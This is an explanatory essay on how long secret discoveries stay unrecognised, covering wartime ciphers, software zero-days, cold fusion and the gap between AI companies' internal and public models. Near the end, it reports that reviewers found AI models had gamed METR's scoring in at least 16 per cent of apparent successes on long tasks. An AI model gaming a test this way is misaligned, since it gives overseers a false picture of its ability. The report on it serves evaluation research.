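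Self-interest may explain more, but the investigators' task also mattered. OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence* shows that Stummel's department was responsible for both the navy's ciphers and their security, so the people who investigated Enigma would have had to report their own failure. Frowein also worked for the navy, but he found the flaw in months because his task was to try to break the cipher. Maertens asked whether anything other than codebreaking could account for what the enemy knew, and in a war full of radar, spies and patrols, something nearly always could.

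The British made the same mistake about their own Naval Cypher No. 3, which carried convoy messages. They corrected it because they were reading Enigma, and in December 1942 the decrypts showed that the Germans were reading the convoy cipher. In March 1943 an American lieutenant, McMahan, saw a decrypted order in which Dönitz suddenly changed his U-boats' course. McMahan suspected that the Germans had read an order diverting a convoy. He had some difficulty persuading the convoy office to show him its messages, but he found that order among them. According to *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a new cipher replaced No. 3 on 10 June. The Germans could not make the same check, because they never broke the Allies' best cipher machines.

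McMahan had put together information that two offices held separately, which the Germans repeatedly failed to do. Meyer writes that the navy apparently did not know about the Polish case, and that the high command did not know about the agent in Washington. He blames a 1940 order from Hitler that restricted secrets to people who needed them. But he also says that navy representatives attended some of the Polish interrogations in 1943, so his evidence about the navy is not entirely consistent. Meselson's doubts came from trusting second-hand testimony less than the analysts did, not from divided knowledge, since the CIA had shown him its reports.

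Deception seems to have worked best on people who had to get their evidence from the deceiver. Soviet officials could control what Meselson saw, because only their doctors could describe the patients and only their government could allow access to the city. They never persuaded the CIA, which also had evidence from American satellites. Maertens likewise relied on Allied messages to learn how the Allies were finding U-boats. The best cover stories were also partly true, since the Allies did have excellent radar, and anthrax was common in livestock around Sverdlovsk.

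If the Germans had admitted that Enigma was insecure, they would have had to modify or replace their main cipher machine in the middle of a war. Yet when a manufacturer was ready in February 1943 to produce an improved rotor that would have made Enigma much harder to break, officials put off the decision because they still considered the machine secure. The German army thought another improvement, a part that operators could rewire, was too much trouble. The US Army had much less at stake, but its fear of being embarrassed again after Langley's crashes similarly made it reluctant to accept the Wrights' offers. To acknowledge the truth, the Soviet government would have had to admit that it had broken a treaty.

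Believing in the accident had no such drawback for the American agencies. President Reagan's administration welcomed the evidence and used it to accuse the Soviet Union of violating the convention. In the same years it accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators, including Meselson, later found unsubstantiated. The agencies were right about Sverdlovsk but wrong about yellow rain, so their five-month lag is not proof of better judgement.

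### Scientists' resistance to discoveries

*Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), by the sociologist Bernard Barber, argues that scientists sometimes reject a correct discovery because it conflicts with their theories, methods or religious beliefs, or because its author is young, obscure or from another field. In one of Barber's examples, the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a paper by Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name, then found merit in it after learning that he wrote it.

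Some of this applies to Enigma. Meyer suspects that senior German cryptanalysts were reluctant to believe that a few young mathematics students had done what they could not. The mistaken belief about how quickly inhaled anthrax develops resembles Barber's case of an established theory that keeps people from accepting new evidence.

But the discoverers in Barber's article wanted other scientists to believe them. They published their results and argued for them, and the sceptics could usually repeat the work. Gregor Mendel, another of Barber's examples, wrote letters to a leading botanist to explain his experiments on heredity. Barber's account does not cover discoverers who hide the evidence or supply a false explanation, as Bletchley Park did when it invented Boniface so that nobody would ask about its bombes. Barber also says little about officials who would have to replace thousands of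 machines if they changed their minds.

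## Are long lags typical, and when is disbelief reasonable?

Most of the recognition lags described so far lasted years, and some lasted decades. But those cases aren't a random sample, so we can't tell from them how long a typical lag is.

### What the famous cases leave out

People retell the Wrights' story because the doubters look foolish in it. Cases of quick recognition make duller stories, but leaving them out makes the average lag look too long. Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, noticed X-rays in November 1895 and mailed photographs of the bones in his wife's hand to colleagues on 1 January 1896. Doctors were using the rays on patients within weeks, because any laboratory with a common type of vacuum tube could repeat the experiment.

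Leaving out secrets that people are still keeping makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. A historian working in 1990 who listed secret discoveries in cryptography would have missed GCHQ's. Suppose ten laboratories each make a discovery in the same year, and five keep it secret for 2 years and five for 20. After ten years, outsiders know about only the first five discoveries and calculate an average lag of 2 years, when the true average is 11.

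The well-known cases also exaggerate how often doubt is a mistake, because historians have little reason to write about officials who correctly turned away cranks.

The first two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and we can't tell from anecdotes which is larger. A better estimate needs a list of cases compiled by someone who didn't know how each would end.

### How long do secret software flaws last?

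Computer security comes closest to providing such a list. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider misuse it, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the program's maker has not yet released a fix. Spies and criminals value zero-days because even careful targets have no fix to install.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined 207 exploits that one anonymous group had built up between 2002 and 2016. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its exploits. More than half were still secret when the count stopped on 1 March 2016. Leaving those out would have made the average lifespan look too short, so the study used survival analysis, a method from medicine for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end.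 This method treats an exploit from 2010 that was still secret in 2016 as having lasted at least six years.

The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no feature that predicted how long an exploit would last, including the type of flaw and whether the program's source code was public, though their sample was small.

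They also calculated what share of a stockpile outsiders would find and publish in a given time. The median was 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 5.76 per cent over a year, and the figure for the whole 14 years was 40 per cent. The yearly figure does not quite match the average life, since a steady risk of 5.76 per cent a year would mean an average life of about 17 years. The average comes from a model of 127 of the exploits, while the yearly figure assumes that the holder regularly removes exposed flaws from the stockpile, so neither can be used in place of the other.

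The group held back another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive. Those were probably still secret, so including them might have raised the average. But the study counted a flaw as exposed only when somebody made it public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government stockpiles worry more about rival agencies that find the same flaw and keep quiet. The 6.9-year average therefore measures how long the public didn't know about a flaw, and the first holder may have been the only one who knew for much less time.

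Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery. They collected more than 2,600 disclosed flaws and found that at least two independent parties had discovered 12.7 per cent of them. The share was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. An earlier version of the paper gave rates about three points higher for the two browsers. The researchers lowered them after noticing that many "duplicates" in Chrome's database came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting twice.

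The two studies sampled different things. People who disclose flaws often do so for a reward, and many of them search the same popular programs, which raises the rate of rediscovery. But the maker then repairs the flaw, which leaves others little time to find it. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. RAND's exploits are a better match for a private capability because their holder meant to keep them. Herr and colleagues also examined a leak of NSA exploits, in which somebody else had already found one of the five serious flaws. They warn against relying on this result because nobody outside the agency knows how many exploits it held.

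Neither rate transfers directly to an aeroplane or an AI model, because a rival has to build its own to match it. A software flaw already exists in code that thousands of people can examine, so a rival only has to notice it.

### Do AI models find the same flaws?

Both studies cover years before AI models could hunt for vulnerabilities. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that a privately known flaw is no longer scarce information, because models are now as good as almost any human researcher and anyone can run them. Other maintainers of widely used software have seen signs of the same thing. A Linux kernel maintainer signing as greg k-h reported that different groups were sending in the same flaw within the few days it takes to fix one. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software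 Samba, told a security mailing list that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs arrived more than once.

A test by the security company Echo seems to contradict them. Echo gave three models the same three open-source projects and the same instructions (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). Of the 121 potential issues left after Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 100 were found by only one model each, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

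| Source | What it counted | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 secret exploits, 2002–2016 | 5.76% in a year, 40% in 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 disclosed flaws | 12.7% |
| Bagnall | Valid Samba security bugs, 2026 | about a third |
| Mitchell | 121 issues that three AI models found, 2026 | 17% |

The contradiction mostly disappears because a small overlap between any two searchers is compatible with very frequent rediscovery when many people are searching. Suppose each model has a 16 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the others. Of 121 flaws found by at least one of three models, we should expect about 101 to be found by only one model, about 19 by two, and about one by all three. Echo's results match this almost exactly. If ten other people search the same code with the same chance of success, the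 probability that at least one of them finds a flaw you already have is 1 − 0.84^10, or 83 per cent.

That calculation wrongly treats every flaw as equally easy to find. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that AI systems had discovered. All ten models found the same 21 flaws, 18 of them in programs written in JavaScript or PHP. All ten missed another 11, nine of them in C, an older language that much basic software uses. Running a model four times instead of once added roughly 12 to 20 flaws, and spreading the same number of runs over different models added even more. Someone who knows of an easy flaw can therefore expect others to find it very soon, but others may not find a hard one for years.

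Vulnerabilities that are hard to rediscover could be the more valuable secrets. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) took six vulnerabilities that the public record links to Mythos, an Anthropic model, and told other models which file to look in. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The paper does not conclude that Mythos was much more capable, because Mythos's users may have searched harder or organised the search better. Stronger models than those tested in May 2026 would probably do better on the same six.

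### Is every discovery bound to be made again?

Sociologists have long argued that a secret discovery will not stay exclusive, because somebody else will make it. In their classic 1922 list, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time, and they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist (AcaWiki, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*). (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes a familiar example, in which Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray, who had also developed a telephone.

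The American sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that he used the case of Henry Cavendish, whose unpublished results other scientists later rediscovered independently. Merton (1963) also observed that scholars had kept rediscovering the fact of multiple discovery for a century and a half.

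Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists only show that multiple discovery is possible. Nobody compiled them from a complete survey of ideas, so they have the same defect as a collection of famous delays. Merton's version is also hard to refute, because if only one person made a discovery, he could reply that others would have made it had they not read about it first. Secret discoveries avoid that difficulty, since outsiders can't read about them, and outsiders did catch up with both GCHQ and the NSA. But they took about three years in one case and sixteen in the other, so even if Merton was right, an organization with a secret discovery could not use his theory to predict how long its lead would last.

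### Papers that wait decades for readers

Published research gives a view of delay without secrecy. Bibliometricians call a paper a "Sleeping Beauty" if other researchers ignore it for years and then suddenly start citing it. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this for 22.4 million papers. They first draw a straight line from the number of citations in the year of publication to the number in the paper's best year. In each year t up to the peak, they compare the line's height, L(t), with the citations the paper actually received, c(t), and add up the gaps:

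B = sum of [L(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t))

A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. A paper that goes uncited until its tenth year, then gets 20 citations that year, scores 90. If those 20 citations come in the twentieth year instead, it scores 190.

The scores showed no gap between ordinary papers and Sleeping Beauties, and Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is "not exceptional". A score of about 33 was enough to put a paper in the top 1 per cent, so both imaginary papers above would be unusual. Studies that set a strict threshold find that long delays followed by sudden fame are rare. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found 989,205 physics papers that nobody had cited in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019),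 using different cut-offs, put the chance of late recognition at about one in a thousand for papers with few or no early citations.

The bigger problem for measuring recognition lags is that citations record use. In 1958 William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphite oxide, and Ke and colleagues date its awakening to 2007. Chemists had little need for the recipe until researchers isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and wanted a way to make more. The 49-year lag reflects late adoption rather than disbelief. The sample also omits about 12.8 million papers in the same database that nobody had ever cited, some of which may yet be recognized.

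One finding that does carry over is that about 80 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field. The people who could use a result were often not the ones who first received it, much as the German army's decrypts in 1939 never reached the cryptanalyst who needed them.

So long disclosure lags are common when a holder wants secrecy and few others are looking. None of these studies measures the belief lag, which requires asking how strongly a given piece of evidence should change a reasonable person's beliefs.

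### How much should one piece of evidence count?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the answer. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose 10,000 people tell a government they have invented a new machine, and 100 of them really have. Of the genuine inventors, 60 per cent can write a detailed, convincing letter, and so can 20 per cent of the other 9,900. A genuine inventor is three times as likely to write such a letter, but the government receives 60 from genuine inventors and 1,980 from the others, so only about 3 per cent of the convincing letters are true.

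A public demonstration is much harder to fake. If a genuine inventor is a thousand times more likely than a false claimant to produce one, the odds that the inventor is genuine rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91 per cent. An official who ignores the letter but believes the demonstration is therefore consistent.

The probability that a claim is true depends heavily on how many such claimants are genuine. If 1 in 10 is, the letter alone raises the probability to 25 per cent. If only 1 in 10,000 is, even the demonstration raises it to just 9 per cent, and a careful observer should ask to see it again under different conditions. A refusal to demonstrate is also evidence. If half of genuine inventors and nearly all false ones would refuse, a refusal halves the odds that the claim is true. The Wrights did roughly this much damage to their own credibility by not flying for observers.

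Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Seven independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 3^7, or 2,187, which raises a probability of 1 per cent to about 96 per cent. Seven newspapers that copy the same report count as one witness, and witnesses the inventor chose provide weaker evidence than witnesses a sceptic found.

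A low probability also doesn't justify doing nothing. If a machine would be worth a million dollars to the government and has a 3 per cent chance of working, it is worth spending up to $30,000 on inquiries. Sending someone to Dayton in 1905 to inquire about the Wright brothers' machine would have cost the US Army far less.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. Fleischmann and Pons passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. Their electrode was made of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They reported that the jar gave off more heat than the electricity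 or any chemical reaction could explain.

Physicists had a strong reason to doubt the claim besides its novelty. When deuterium nuclei fuse, about half of the reactions release a neutron. One watt of heat from fusion should therefore come with about a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone working beside the jar. Fleischmann and Pons reported tens of thousands a second. Their supporters suggested an unknown form of fusion that releases heat with hardly any neutrons, but then physicists would have had to accept both that fusion could happen in a jar and that it happened in a way no one had seen before.

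The claimants had some credibility. Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society, and some laboratories soon announced they had confirmed parts of the result. One of them, Georgia Tech, withdrew its announcement within days because its neutron detector had been reacting to heat. Utah's legislature voted $5 million for research in April. On 1 May, 39 days after the press conference, a team from the California Institute of Technology told a meeting of physicists in Baltimore that it had tried many versions of the experiment and found nothing. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy judged the evidence unpersuasive. It advised against a special programme but was open to modest funding for careful experiments.

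Later work has not confirmed the original claim. A Google-funded team spent several years on new experiments and reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it found no evidence of cold fusion.

On the day Fleischmann and Pons announced cold fusion in 1989, an outsider could not easily have distinguished their claim from the Wrights'. Both pairs had a commercial reason to hold back details, and both contradicted respected experts. The sceptics of cold fusion did better than the Board of Ordnance mainly because they tested the claim in their laboratories. If cold fusion had been real, their doubts would have delayed its acceptance by only a few weeks.

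### How often are warnings false alarms?

Officials who doubt a warning often excuse their hesitation by pointing to past scares that came to nothing. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this excuse in a chapter of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a report by the European Environment Agency. They found 88 cases in the literature that critics of regulation had called false alarms. For each case, they checked whether regulators had acted on a suspected danger that later evidence showed did not exist.

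Only four of the 88 passed that test. One was the American swine flu scare of 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The other three were the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize blight. In most of the remaining cases, the danger was real, scientists had not yet settled the matter, regulators had never acted, or the dispute was about weighing one risk against another.

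The finding is stronger evidence against the list of 88 than for warnings in general. Hansen and Tickner did not count unsettled cases as false alarms, though some may still turn out to be. Nor did they count scares that regulators ignored, which would matter to a government deciding whether to believe a new warning. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions carry risks of their own, so a restriction can do harm even when the danger is real. Hansen and Tickner's test does not measure that harm. They and the agency also favoured precaution, and other judges might have sorted the doubtful cases differently.

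Four out of 88 is therefore not the probability that the next warning is false. To estimate that, someone would have to record warnings as they arrive, including those that are soon forgotten, and follow them for decades. Most of the 88 were also about harm from a product or practice whose existence nobody disputed, whereas a person who reports a secret weapon or an unreleased model has to show that it exists.

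### What a holder has to show

Someone with a new capability who wants strangers to believe in it needs evidence that false claimants would find hard to produce. Detail and sincerity are poor evidence because cranks' claims are often detailed and sincere too. A costly commitment is better. When the US Army invited bids for an aeroplane in December 1907, it required each bidder to deposit 10 per cent of the price. More than forty people sent bids, but only three, including the Wrights, paid the deposit, so the Army had narrowed the field before it saw a single flight.

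The best evidence lets the audience check the result without trusting the holder. Frisch and Peierls came close by naming an experiment that could prove them wrong. Röntgen did it by describing equipment that his readers already owned. For some capabilities, the holder can prove the result and keep the method secret, which the Wrights could not do. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit number and challenged readers to find its two prime factors. A group succeeded in 1994, and anyone who doubted them could multiply the factors to check.

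A holder who isn't ready to reveal anything can still prepare proof for later by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. In practice, nobody can work out the document from its hash or produce a different document with the same hash. An agency that publishes the hash of a secret paper today can release the paper decades later and prove that it had written the paper before publishing the hash. GCHQ could not have done this in 1973 because suitable hash functions did not yet exist.

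## How far are AI companies' unreleased models ahead of what outsiders know?

AI companies have working models for some time before the public can use them. The delay was about seven months in one well-known early case and about ten in another. The pattern changed in autumn 2026, when Anthropic published some mathematical results within days of getting them, but neither it nor OpenAI released the models that produced their new mathematics. Outsiders now learn quickly about a few of these models' abilities but can't check what else the models can do.

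### GPT-4, o1 and the olympiad model

OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model in March 2023, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a spring 2026 essay published by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and solve problems, and test it for dangers. OpenAI spent part of the seven months on these later stages, so the model it had in August 2022 was not yet the one that customers got. The disclosure lag is seven months only if we count the capability as working from the end of pre-training.

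The lag for OpenAI's o1 was longer but is harder to date. o1 was the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Buck and Anders say that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to September 2024. The true lag could be longer, because the project may have started earlier, or shorter, because an early research project is not a finished model. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew the main technique.

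In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August, was a different model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay by Acharya and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, said the olympiad model would stay unreleased for months. The public therefore heard about the ability long before anyone outside OpenAI could test the model.

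Anthropic similarly published test results for Mythos one month after it began using the model internally. In the spring, Buck and Anders understood that Anthropic had no plans to release the model.

### Publishing the result and keeping the model

On 16 October 2026 an internal Anthropic model found a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of n yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the choices. Trying all the combinations takes 2^n steps, so each extra choice doubles the work. Many computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the number of steps must grow exponentially with n for every method. The method in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) takes 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is a quantity that shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows. The model found the core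 of the method without human input while writing 14 million tokens, or word fragments.

Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model on the presentation and posted the paper on 27 October, so the disclosure lag was 11 days. A day earlier, OpenAI had released a similar result that one of its internal models had found independently. Anthropic may have published when it did because OpenAI had gone first, in which case the lag would have been longer without a competitor.

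The lag was shorter still for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude. His timeline runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the proof on 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He published the proof four days later, on Friday 20 November. The previous Sunday night, he had messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about going public (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude*). Alpöge wrote that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), probably Anthropic's stock-market launch,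 which took place the day before he published.

Hardly anyone could have judged the proof by reading it. One expert told Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* that Alpöge's short explanation "reads like it was written by an insane person". But Alpöge had also released the argument as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs and announced the next day that the proof was valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The belief lag was therefore one day, though a few months earlier most mathematicians would have taken such a claim for a crank's.

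| Case | Starting date | What outsiders received | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pre-training ends, August 2022 | The model, March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o1 | Q* exists by November 2023 | The model, September 2024 | about 10 months |
| Mythos | Internal use begins | Test results | about 1 month |
| 3-SAT algorithm | 16 October 2026 | A paper, 27 October | 11 days |
| Riemann proof | 16 November 2026 | A proof in Lean, 20 November | 4 days |

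The shorter lags towards the bottom of the table don't show that companies have become more open, because the first two lags end when outsiders could use the model and the other three end when outsiders learned about it. A model good enough to find the 3-SAT algorithm must also have existed before the algorithm was found, so Anthropic had the general ability for more than 11 days before anyone outside heard of the result.

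We know even less about OpenAI's lags. Quanta Magazine lists ten mathematical results that the company published on 1 August, hundreds of papers on 6 October and three more results on 26 October. OpenAI had probably held some of the October papers for a while, since it published hundreds on one day.

The disclosures also gave outsiders a poor idea of what was coming. A week before the Riemann proof, and a month after OpenAI's hundreds of papers, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still for a proof around 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters rarely update their entries, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

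### Are companies holding back more than they used to?

Buck and Anders think insiders don't learn much before outsiders do. Buck estimated that a job at a leading AI company would be as useful to him as a crystal ball that could see 2.5 months into the future, which was close to the median answer from the company staff he had asked. He thinks the figure is small because companies don't have much private information that matters for safety. Competition also pushes them to release new models quickly. OpenAI had a large lead when it launched ChatGPT, but it probably could no longer hold back its best model for seven months. Developers whose models anyone can download were also not far behind, so the leading companies could not have had many important technical secrets.

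Buck's figure is his own judgement, based on conversations and a few cases. He talks to company researchers all the time, so a regulator or a journalist would learn more than he would from a job inside a company. The figure also covers everything useful for making AI safe, including how companies train their models to behave and how far their managers can be trusted. It therefore doesn't measure how far ahead internal models are, though people could easily read it that way.

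In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025), Acharya and Delaney argued that more and more of the best systems were hidden inside companies. They relied on the olympiad model and on incentives. A company with a model that speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to its rivals, and Google already had an internal coding assistant trained on its private data. They also mention that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The leak shows that a company can have dozens of models the public has never used, but not that any of them was better than the ones on sale. *The Hidden AI Frontier* gives no series of dates showing that the delays are getting longer, and says only that the gap "could widen". *AI Behind Closed Doors* made the same argument from incentives four months earlier. It expected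 companies to reduce outside access to their best systems and never release some of them.

The strongest evidence that companies are holding back more powerful models came in November 2026. For the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some staff wanted to use the most advanced models only internally, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

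The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Employees who fear a release have a reason to stress how strong the models are, and a company selling its shares might also benefit from that impression. But the mathematical results show that strong unreleased models exist, and neither company disputed this in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

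In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the delay to grow for more ordinary reasons. Before a release, a company has to build filters against misuse, design the product, deal with lawyers and cloud providers, and teach the model skills its own researchers don't need, such as making slides. This work takes staff away from building the next model. Each release may also alarm the public and invite regulation. If a company thinks the first developer to reach much more advanced AI will make most of the money, the income from selling today's model may not seem worth the trouble.

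The Redwood and Axios accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because half a year of fast progress separates them. Buck and Anders predicted that the trend could reverse if AI sped up one company's research so much that it was solidly ahead and felt no pressure to release. Mills describes a somewhat different situation, in which two companies were holding models back at the same time. They had found similar 3-SAT algorithms within the same month, so neither seems to have been far ahead. They held the models back because of safety, which can delay a release even when competition is fierce.

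Most likely, release delays shortened between 2023 and early 2026, and companies have kept their strongest models internal for longer since then. The evidence for shorter delays is a handful of dates, and the evidence for the later change is mostly anonymous testimony. Outsiders could settle the question if they knew when each internal model came into use and how it scored on the same tests as the public models, but disclosure laws only partly cover internal use.

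### Converting months into capability

Seven months matters more when models are improving quickly. To convert a delay into a difference in capability, we need to know how fast models improve, and the most widely used measure is the time horizon, from the testing organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them.
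2. An AI model attempts the same tasks several times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

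Between 2019 and 2024 the time horizon of the best public models doubled about every seven months. Progress has since become faster. As of October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If internal models are ahead by a lag L and the doubling time is D, then

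gap = 2^(L/D)

A seven-month lag means a twofold gap if model capability doubles every seven months, and a gap of about 3.4 times if it doubles every four. The table uses the measured figures.

| Lag | Gap if models double every 7 months | Gap if they double every 129 days | Range for 104 to 158 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1–1.2 |
| 2.5 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4–1.7 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.5–4.1 |
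| 10 months | 2.7 | 5.1 | 3.8–7.6 |

A gap of 3.1 means the internal model can handle tasks about three times as long, not that it is three times as intelligent or dangerous. According to Metavert, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a public model from early 2026. A model seven months ahead would have one of about 38 hours.

The formula also helps with the dispute over the trend. When the doubling time fell from seven months to 129 days, a company would have had to cut its delay by the same proportion to keep the gap at a factor of 2. If Buck's 2.5 months were the actual delay, the gap in spring 2026 would have been about 1.5, smaller than for GPT-4, even though models were improving faster. Patel, by contrast, argues that a constant delay will hide more and more capability in the future if progress continues to accelerate. Outsiders don't know L for the models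 that Mills describes, so they can't use the formula to calculate the gap.

An index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests, shows the same change. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In seven months, the score would rise about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one. For comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1, which it followed by four months.

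All these conversions assume that internal models improve at the same rate as public ones, but the public rate changes when companies shorten or lengthen the delay before release. Suppose the capability of internal models doubles every five months, and over 15 months companies cut their delay from seven months to two. The public then sees 20 months of progress in 15 months and measures a doubling time of 3.75 months. Some of the recent acceleration could therefore come from quicker releases. If companies are now lengthening the delay, the public figures understate the rate of internal progress.

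The test is also reaching its limit. METR (2026) reports that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and that it has had to develop longer ones. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not properly measure the 38-hour model in the example. Reviewers also found that models had gamed the scoring in at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

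### Abilities the developer has not found

Unlike the Wright brothers, who knew that they could fly, an AI company may not know everything its own model can do, because the abilities develop during training and staff discover them only by trying things. A success proves that the model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, different tools or more computing time.

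Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound, which is a partial result. If Sumner had stopped after the first session, Anthropic would have had good reason to think the model couldn't produce such a result.

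Rare successes are easy to miss even with careful testing. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand independent attempts. Someone who tries six times has a 99.4 per cent chance of seeing only failures, and someone who tries 650 times still has a 52 per cent chance. But a company that runs thousands of attempts and checks the answers automatically, as it can with proofs in Lean, would almost always find a solution.

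Testers therefore spend much of their effort on elicitation, finding the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance. METR first practises on a small set of tasks, chooses the software through which the model will act, and fixes any failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then makes about a thousand runs, six for each task, and people review the suspicious ones. This takes at least one to two weeks when the test already exists and METR knows the field well. METR sometimes has access to models before their release, but it publishes a time horizon only after the model is public.

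Developers can be surprised after a release too. Buck and Anders recall that ChatGPT's success astonished even the people who built it. Anthropic learned only after launching a preview of Mythos that Claude could find mathematical flaws in encryption methods themselves, as well as mistakes in the programs that use them.

A model's abilities can also depend on who is using it. Most of OpenAI's 377 October results came from a single prompt each, while Alpöge worked with Claude for months, according to Torres. In Quanta Magazine's view, the Riemann proof needed his expertise. Anthropic could prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 because it had the model and Alpöge. An employee without his training might have used the same model for months and reported that it could not prove the hypothesis. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", so he had not known beforehand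 how much it could contribute.

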